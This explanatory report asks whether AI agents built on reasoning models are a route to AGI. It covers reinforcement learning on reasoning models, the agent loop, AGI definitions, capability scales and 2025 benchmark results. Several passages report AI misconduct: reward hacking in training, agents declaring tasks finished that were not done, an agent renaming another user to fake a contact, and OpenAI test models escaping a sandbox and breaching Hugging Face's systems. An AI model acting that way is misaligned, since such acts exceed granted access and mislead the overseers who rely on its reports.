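# Are AI agents built on reasoning models a route to artificial general intelligence?

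## What reasoning models, agents and AGI are

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the result, until the task ends. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software. Many people expect agents of this kind to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, while others expect the approach to fall well short of it. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the words "agent", "AGI" and "route" in several senses without saying so.

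### From predicting text to reasoning

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or piece of a word, which the software handles as a number. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it on a very large body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable.

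In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word requires a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. For example, a model can only continue a physics solution correctly if its weights encode some physics. He concludes that the range of things a user can ask for therefore becomes open-ended.

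A model's context is the text it can read at one moment. Apart from its training, the context is the model's only source of information about a task. Whatever the model writes is added to the context, so writing out intermediate steps helps by letting it use earlier partial results. Researchers discovered this technique in 2022 and called it chain-of-thought prompting. At that time users had to ask for the steps, but reasoning models are trained to produce them.

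The training works by trial and error on tasks whose results software can check. Its usual technical name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier methods used a second neural network, the reward model, to score each answer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

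*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward went to attempts with the right result, which a simple rule could check because the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The format reward went to attempts that followed a prescribed layout. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had observed reward hacking, in which a model in a long training run can find ways to score well with a reward model without solving the problem.

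Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm that uses these rewards to adjust the weights, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes the text of the two right attempts more probable and the text of the other six less probable, in proportion to those distances. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them, so the training needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

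Nobody tells the model which steps were good. DeepSeek still found that accuracy rose during training and that the answers grew longer, although it had not rewarded length. The model also began to go back over what it had written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning texts, reports that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where it does this. The output was hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek used a longer training process for the finished model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this process as alternating between imitating examples and reinforcement learning, with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety added only in the last round, once the reasoning skills were solid.

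Checking an outcome often takes much less work than demonstrating how to reach it. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, consider this the main reason reinforcement learning took over from imitation in building agents. To teach a model to write a research report by imitation, people would have to record every search and decision, which would be prohibitively expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids that work only if the outcome can be checked, though, and there is no good check for a research report, since readers judge it by qualities such as insight.

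### The agent loop

A model needs a harness to act. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and controls what it sees at each step. In early agents, the harness also did much of the planning. An engineer wrote a fixed script that called the model for one step at a time. Later, as Sang and colleagues recount, developers applied reinforcement learning to whole attempts at a task, including the tool calls, which moved the choice of which tool to use and when from the script into the model's weights. Their example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

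Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the behaviour of such an agent as a product of two probabilities:

p(thought, action | history) = p(thought | history) × p(action | history, thought)

The history is everything the agent has read, written and done so far. The model produces reasoning from the history, then produces an action from the history and the reasoning. Only the action affects anything outside the model.

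*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex in enough detail to follow a small job through it. For example, an online shop might charge the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes. The owner opens Codex in the folder with the shop's program and asks it to fix the bug.

The harness now assembles the context, starting with standing instructions for the model and a list describing the available tools. One tool runs commands on the computer, one keeps a plan up to date, and another searches the web. The harness then adds the permissions (which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, and when it must ask the owner), any instructions the owner keeps on file, the name of the current folder, and finally the request. The context does not yet include any of the shop's code.

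The model reads this and produces some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command that searches the folder for the word "discount". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command and appends the output, a list of files, to the context. Then it sends the whole text to the model again, and the model makes a tool call to read one of the files. The same process repeats for a command that runs the shop's tests, an edit to the line that applies the second discount to the wrong amount, and another run of the tests. The harness stops when the model writes a message to the owner and makes no further tool call.

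The job can go wrong because the loop Bolin describes ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the bug is fixed. If none of the shop's tests involves two discount codes, they may all pass while the shop keeps charging customers the wrong price, and the model will report success in its closing message.

The agent can also misread the code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote his project nanochat in an unusual style. In an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he says that agents kept misunderstanding the code because they had absorbed so many typical ways of doing things from the internet, but that they were very good at boilerplate. A discount calculation in an ordinary web shop is close to boilerplate, so the agent is fairly unlikely to misread it.

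Each pass through the loop makes the text longer, and the harness sends all of it every time, so the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by storing the work already done on the unchanged beginning. A model can take in only a certain number of tokens at once, and a long job, in which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, can reach this limit. Codex therefore compacts the conversation when it passes a threshold, replacing it with a shorter version. The agent loses any detail left out of that version unless it looks it up again.

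OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much these housekeeping choices matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

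OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later found a similar gap with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with a minimal harness and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning and compacted the record. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and Sang and colleagues go too far in defining the newest agents as identical with the model. Which score to quote is disputed. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its customers use, while ARC Prize reports both scores and believes that a future AGI should manage with the minimal interface.

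### Two senses of "agent"

Everything so far concerns an agent in the technical sense, a model that runs tools in a loop. Karpathy means something else by the word. In the same interview he describes an agent as something like an employee or an intern whom one would hire, and says that present systems just don't work by that standard: they lack intelligence, cannot operate a computer well enough, and forget what one tells them. Willison, a software developer who had called 2025 the year of agents only a day earlier, noticed that the two of them were not really in conflict. Agents that replace a human and keep learning on the job were not arriving in 2025, he agreed, while coding agents that are good at running tools in a loop were already there. (Karpathy's estimate was that the hireable kind would take about a decade.)

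The difference between the two senses of "agent" is clearest after a job is finished. An employee who repairs the discount bug knows the shop's code a little better the next morning. The agent's weights haven't changed, and its next conversation starts with a fresh context unless the harness has saved some notes. The agent lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. "Agents work" can therefore be true of the loop without being true of the colleague, and a forecast about agents is hard to interpret without knowing which sense the forecaster means. From here on, this report uses "agent" in the technical sense and calls the other kind a worker one could hire.

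### Three definitions of AGI

The term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how its meaning has shrunk since. Older tests of a generally intelligent machine included physical skills, such as entering a stranger's house and making a pot of coffee. As robots remained clumsy, the physical requirement disappeared. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This last definition suits software agents well. Three definitions now matter most for the argument about these agents.

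**Economic work.** OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The relevant evidence is which jobs systems do in workplaces, how well, at what cost and with how much supervision. However, "most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and if the work includes nursing and plumbing, an agent confined to a computer may never qualify. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the principles published in April 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

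**Breadth of cognitive ability.** *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human intelligence tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. People call this jagged ability, meaning that a system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy.

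Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. Showing that an AI is human-level in their sense takes a broad battery of tests with no large gap in the results. One worry is that their list of abilities describes the human mind, and a machine might do the same things by other means. Some psychologists question the idea of general intelligence itself. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that people don't have general intelligence either, because abilities can interfere with each other, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

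**Efficiency in learning new skills.** The ARC Prize Foundation considers the economic definition a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence. The argument goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. Skill at a task depends on prior knowledge and practice, so a developer with unlimited training data can raise a system's skill as far as they like. A high score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, using no more resources than they do.

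Here the evidence has to come from tasks that the developers did not anticipate, and it has to include how much experience the system needed. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player makes from first contact with a game and compares the count with that of human testers. The count leaves out what the model learned in training, which the designers try to neutralize by building the games from ideas that every small child has, such as objects and gravity. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less. A model trained on the internet can therefore be an efficient learner by ARC-AGI-3's count and still fail Bach's standard, however few moves it needs.

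A system could meet the economic definition of AGI but not ARC Prize's. A company might go through the labour market one occupation at a time, collecting records of the work, building an automatic check of the results and training a single large model until it outperforms people. After some years the model would do most paid work better than humans, with hardly any supervision. If a new trade then appeared for which nobody had records, a person could learn it in a month, but the model couldn't do it until the company had gone through another round of collecting and training. The model would be AGI by the charter's definition but not by ARC Prize's, because all its skills came from the company's data collection and training. If it retained nothing from what it encountered between rounds, it would also score zero for memory storage on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Conversely, a system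 that learns very quickly would meet ARC Prize's definition but be no use to an employer until somebody had taught it the job.

Such a model may be impossible in practice. Most jobs contain surprises, and a system that could not learn from them might never outperform people at the majority of jobs. The two definitions would then cover the same machines. Still, the example is less far-fetched than it looks. The foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that today's reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and correctness can be checked exactly. It expects industry to pay for such checks in one domain after another, as far as they are profitable, which is what the imagined company plans to do.

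Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that proposals like these measure three different quantities, though people tend to treat them as three estimates of the same one. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little data on whether systems were replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself and nobody has repeated the exercise, so it is more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement. It does explain how some people can claim that AGI has arrived while others, looking at the same systems, claim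 that it is decades away.

### What "route to AGI" can mean

People who call agents a route to AGI may mean that improving present agents is enough to reach it, through larger models, more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and better harnesses. This sufficiency claim is testable only if one says in advance what counts as an improvement of present agents, because otherwise any future breakthrough could count as one. Reasoning models were themselves a borderline case, because they combined an old kind of model with a new kind of training. Once the definition is set, the claim gains support if agents also get better at tasks for which nobody built a check, and if known weaknesses, such as memory, disappear as developers continue with the same methods. A weakness that persists while other scores rise would be evidence against it.

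The more modest component claim is that agents are a necessary part of AGI, but at least one other part is missing. Karpathy's complaints fit this reading, since he lists the lack of continual learning and other deficits as problems to work through and does not propose abandoning agents. Researchers can look for evidence by adding a candidate for the missing part to an agent and seeing what happens. It is much harder to show that agents are necessary than that they are useful. A system that became general without anything like an agent loop would show that they are not necessary. Without such a system, researchers can only look at which abilities appear when a model can act and see the results, and which do not.

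According to the research claim, agents will do the research that finds whatever else AGI requires. An agent would not have to be general to do this; it could be excellent at machine-learning research and hopeless at everything else. The evidence therefore has to come from research itself: how much of the work agents complete without help, whether their results hold up when checked, and whether the field moves faster as a result. An agent's failures at running a shop or playing an unfamiliar game matter here only if research requires the same abilities.

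The claim "agents are a route to AGI" has nine possible readings, because there are three definitions of AGI and three kinds of route. Strong evidence for one reading may be almost irrelevant to another. For example, if a firm hands its bookkeeping to agents, that is some evidence that agents are sufficient for AGI in the economic sense, but very little evidence about whether they can learn a new skill as fast as a person.

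The opposing view is that agents are a dead end. ARC Prize stated an early form of it in 2024, when it announced its first competition. It said that progress towards AGI had stalled, that "more scale will not enable LLMs [large language models] to learn new skills", and that the field needed new architectures or algorithms. Later results support the claim about scale better than the idea that language models could not progress further. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC Prize's original test, however large they had become. Reasoning models did make progress, so a new idea was necessary, but developers could add it to a language model. By September 2026 ARC Prize was calling GPT-6 Astra meaningful progress towards generalization, while declining to call it AGI.

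People who call agents a "dead end" today often mean only that agents alone won't be enough for AGI. They can still accept that agents are an indispensable component of it or help researchers find what comes next, so the usefulness of agents doesn't refute their claim. Agents would be a dead end in the full sense only if they hit a limit that persisted despite further scaling, new training methods and better harnesses, and if neither the design of their successor nor the research behind it drew on agents.

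## Accounts that divide progress towards AGI into stages

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, have each proposed a scale for measuring progress towards AGI. OpenAI's five levels classify systems by what they do, such as conversing or acting for a user. Google DeepMind's scale classifies them by how well they perform compared with people, and across how wide a range of tasks. The same agent can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other.

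### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its scale to employees at a meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gives most of the criteria:

1. Chatbots can converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
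4. Innovators can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organization.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes shorter definitions from an OpenAI document, two of which are looser. Agents are "systems that can take actions", with no mention of working for several days, and innovators, the fourth level, are AI that "can aid in invention". A search engine can aid in invention, so whether any AI has reached that level depends heavily on which definition is used. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress.

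At that meeting OpenAI's leaders placed the company on the first level and close to the second. In September 2024, after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported Altman as saying that the model took the company to the beginning of the second level. The Rundown AI's *openai o1 achieves level 2* reported that he thought agents could follow "relatively quickly". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had been more cautious that summer. The Decoder reported that he thought agents would not act reliably until GPT-6, then two generations away.

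When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). His statement is hard to translate into a level because AGI is not on OpenAI's list of levels, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. The Decoder had matched the charter's definition of AGI with level 5. On that reading, Brockman's belief implies that OpenAI has a system able to do the work of an organization, but the jobs in the launch video were on the scale of formatting a contract and booking a tennis court.

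The vagueness also had commercial consequences. Goldman notes that in 2024 OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance means how a system compares with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. For generality, a system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table are from September 2023.

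| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Online workers doing small tasks by hand |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
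| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks, so its level depends mostly on its weaker abilities. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a system must meet the minimum on 90 of them. A model scores at the 95th percentile on 40 tasks, at the 60th on 35, and below the median on the other 25. It reaches the Competent minimum, which is the median, on only 75 tasks, so it is an Emerging AGI. If its developer raises its scores on 15 of the weakest tasks to just above the median, it becomes a Competent AGI, although its best skills have not changed.

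The pass mark in this example is invented, because Morris and colleagues decline to set one and don't supply the tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also fail at some things. Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in having several levels rather than a single yes-or-no threshold, because this makes it harder to change the criteria for AGI once a system meets them. However, he objects that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs more detail, and that Google DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

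Another complaint is that generality is treated as all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it in steps instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the proposal as having five levels, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Grading suits agents better, since an agent that can run a whole accounts department is broader than a spelling checker but may still be far from general.

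The levels help explain why people disagree about when AGI will arrive or whether it already has. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many existing definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter is more demanding, closer to Exceptional AGI. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the day were already AGI, a claim that fits the Emerging level.

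### The separate scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues also grade how much people leave to a system. The online shop with the faulty discount calculation can illustrate the six steps:

- At level 0, the owner finds and fixes the bug alone.
- At level 1, AI as a tool, she does the job herself with a program that flags spelling mistakes in the code.
- At level 2, AI as a consultant, she asks a model to suggest a correction and decides what to do with it.
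- At level 3, AI as a collaborator, she and the model plan the repair and divide the work as equals.
- At level 4, AI as an expert, the model leads the repair while she gives guidance and feedback.
- At level 5, AI as an agent, the model looks after the shop's software without supervision.

Greater capability makes higher steps possible, but people choose which step to use. An owner who could leave everything to the software may still want to approve each price change. Similarly, a driving instructor may switch off a car's self-driving system so that a pupil can learn to drive.

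*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these steps describe how people deploy a system and leave out how far the system directs itself. An agent might work for days once instructed but never start anything unprompted. The objection is right that the steps don't measure self-direction. But Morris and colleagues set out to describe a relationship between people and machines, which is more useful to know when deciding what permissions to give an agent.

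Morris and colleagues use the word "agent" in a much more demanding sense than OpenAI's scale does. They assume that a level 5 agent acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed, and they expect such agents to become feasible with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI put agents in the middle of its scale, before systems that innovate.

### Where three kinds of system stand

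| System | OpenAI's level | Google DeepMind's level | Usual autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model (ChatGPT, 2023) | 1 | Emerging AGI | 2, consultant |
| Reasoning model (o1, 2024) | Beginning of 2 | Emerging AGI | 2, consultant |
| Agent of 2026 (GPT-6 Astra with tools) | 3 on the looser wording; arguably 4 in mathematics | Emerging or Competent AGI, depending on the tasks | 3 or 4, depending on permissions |

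The levels for ChatGPT and o1 are the ones the companies themselves assigned, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise note that systems from around 2024 reach only Emerging AGI in this scheme. The row for the 2026 agent applies the published criteria, and people could reasonably dispute it.

The agent clearly takes actions, as OpenAI's scale requires, but whether it can do so for several days depends on the job and on how many mistakes the user will tolerate. On Google DeepMind's scale, the difficulty is learning new skills. Morris and colleagues call such abilities key prerequisites for generality, but they leave open whether a system must pass particular tasks to hold a level. If learning on the job is required, an agent whose weights stay fixed after training has a serious gap that a high score in programming can't make up for. If learning is only one group of tasks among many, the same agent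 may well be Competent. The move from chat model to reasoning model to agent therefore looks like steady progress on OpenAI's scale, but it may all fall within one level of Google DeepMind's.

### Whether the stages must come in order

Altman has described OpenAI's levels as each leading to the next. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, he said that reasoning models would make it possible to develop agents, which would then lead to systems that innovate.

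The first link, from reasoning to agents, has good support. An agent reasons before each action, so better reasoning tends to produce better actions. Reasoning models made agents much more capable, but agents didn't strictly require them, since early scripted agents came first.

The link from agents to innovators is weaker. Morris and colleagues judge that AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, and they cite protein folding as an example of AI advancing discovery. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or act on a user's behalf, so it contributed to science without passing through the earlier levels. OpenAI could answer that its scale covers only general-purpose systems.

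That answer doesn't cover a general-purpose model that produces new mathematics but still fails at routine office work. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. The same model might still fail at paying a small firm's suppliers. In a hypothetical firm, one supplier always sends its invoices twice and the manager expects a phone call before any large payment, but nobody has written either practice down. The model might pay one invoice twice and make a large payment without calling, which a clerk with a month's experience would not do. Axios cautions that it is not yet clear how well Astra handles advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

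This model would be on level 4 in mathematics without having reached level 3 in office work. This seems odd only because the levels resemble a human career, in which people usually learn to carry out assignments before they make discoveries. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that software can check, and software can check a formal proof much more easily than whether a payment followed a firm's unwritten customs.

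OpenAI could defend the order of its levels by requiring an innovator to work in many fields without help, so that Astra's contribution to one result wouldn't qualify. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to decide how many fields are enough, and that would require a measure of generality, which the five levels don't include. Alternatively, the order could be a forecast of when each kind of system becomes common. An early innovator would then be consistent with the scheme, but the order would no longer show that one stage causes the next. The step to level 5 is doubtful for a similar reason. Many taxi firms and grocers employ no inventors, so a group of competent agents might run such a business before any of them invents anything.

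The performance levels on Google DeepMind's scale are ordered by definition, because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them. This order doesn't imply that reaching one level helps a system reach the next. A developer might take a system from below the median to above the 90th percentile in one round of training, without releasing anything in between. Morris and colleagues expect uneven progress, and suggest only that a system that gains the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level faster.

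Their scheme can also accommodate the mathematician that fails at invoices, which has Exceptional performance on some tasks and a lower general level. The general level alone hides this unevenness, so Morris and colleagues recommend that developers document the whole mixture of levels for each model. In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) go further and propose testing ten faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical so far, since good tests are scarce for several of the faculties.

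The later paper also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most of them can't program, so beating half of them at programming is much easier than beating half of all programmers. The same percentile therefore represents a different level of performance in each paper.

### Objections to the upper levels and to AGI as a milestone

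Bloomberg's headline ties OpenAI's scale to "human-level" problem solving, but critics have objected that the scale's upper levels go well beyond human level. No single person can do the work of a large organization. An innovator that regularly made discoveries that no human had made might be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best human minds across many fields. Even a level 2 reasoner would solve problems at a doctorate level with a speed and range of knowledge that no graduate has.

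The scale's defenders can reply that these levels only require AI to match humans. People invent things all the time, and an organization may be a shop with three employees. Running such a shop is ordinary human work, while running a car manufacturer single-handedly is not. The reply is reasonable, but level 5 then covers both the shop and the car manufacturer, which are too different to belong to one stage.

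Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, reject the assumption that reaching AGI would be a decisive event. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion had immediate consequences and left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train staff and reorganize, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will require the same work.

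They imagine a much better version of o3 that can find any web page and run any code. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. It would arguably satisfy some definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many real jobs, partly because it couldn't learn skills from experience without further training. If a company announced that this system was AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

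Morris and colleagues disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about the effects. They write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", but they offer little argument for it. One argument would be that agents operate software that firms already have, so they should spread faster than electric motors did. Kapoor and Narayanan are very sceptical that agents can be "drop-in replacements" for workers. History supports their view of the economy, though all their examples are technologies that could not help with their own introduction.

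Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weaker on safety. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its environment allows it to do, and they argue that people can limit power however much capability grows. In July 2026, however, it was disclosed that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had meant to give the models that power, and the breach happened without decades of adoption. OpenAI later slowed the release of Astra because the model might cross a threshold for hacking ability. Kapoor and Narayanan could say that the environment was badly designed, which would fit their view that the problem lies in the environment. Even so, it is hard to maintain that no capability threshold can have sudden effects.

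Their narrower claim about AGI still holds, because a system can become dangerous at hacking without being general. They make a similar concession about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. They consider unlimited acceleration unlikely but admit they could be wrong, and they want early warnings of it. They add that AGI would be a poor warning sign, because AGI and unlimited acceleration could each arrive without the other.

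### What the stages are useful for

A scale can be useful without predicting what comes next. If a company says it has built AGI, a buyer can use Google DeepMind's levels to ask which level the company means, on which tasks and compared with whom. The autonomy scale helps with decisions about deployment because it separates what an agent could do from what its owner should let it do. Burnell and colleagues warn that general tests cannot replace trying a system on the actual work, and they recommend testing the whole system, including its tools.

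Thresholds can also determine when a developer must add safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Their main measure is perplexity, which comes from the basic task of predicting text:

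perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Using perplexity avoids arguments about what counts as an innovator. However, it measures only the model and not the harness, which made such a difference to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

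## How well agents worked in 2025 and how far they have come

To place an agent on either company's scale, we need to know how well it does real work. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported.

Altman's prediction that agents may change companies' output is much stronger than his prediction that they may join the workforce. A firm can let an agent join its workforce by giving it an account on the company's computers, but the firm's output changes only if colleagues can use the agent's work without redoing it. Because Altman wrote "may", nothing that happened in 2025 could strictly have proved him wrong.

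*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes companies in mid-2025 advertising agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. These assistants struggle to find users, while specialized coding agents begin to transform programming. In the scenario, that year's agents are impressive in hand-picked examples but unreliable in practice, and the best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month.

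In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the people who wrote the scenario compared it with events. They judged its description of unreliable agents broadly accurate, and thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected. On their numerical predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real bugs in open-source software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

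The authors graded their own predictions, and some, such as "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows", were hard to get wrong. The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category before combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By any of these figures, progress was slower than in the scenario but still fast.

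### An imaginary software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with internal websites for code, documents and project management, and a chat service on which language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks cover software development, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. Some require the agent to ask a colleague for information missing from the instructions.

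Each task has several checkpoints, and for most of them a short program checks whether the agent has reached them. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint. A second measure gives some credit for unfinished work:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 0.375, while one that earns all four scores 1.

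The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3% with partial credit. It earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were a long way from success.

Some of them are mistakes that a person would hardly ever make. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, was told to talk to Chen Xinyi, and declared the task finished without contacting her. Others got stuck on a welcome message because they failed to click the "x" that closes it. Another agent couldn't find the right person to ask on the chat service, so it renamed another user to the name it was looking for.

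Agents did better at software development than at administration and finance, although people usually need more training to write software than to fill in a spreadsheet. Xu and colleagues suspect this has to do with training data. There is plenty of public code, and the industry competes on coding tests, while companies keep their administrative records private. The researchers did not measure how well human professionals do on the same tasks, so the 30.3% can't be compared with a human score. The tasks are also easier than much office work, since a program had to be able to check them.

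### Freelance projects and office documents

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals have already completed, most of them collected from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D product animations, architectural drawings, music, games and data analysis. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

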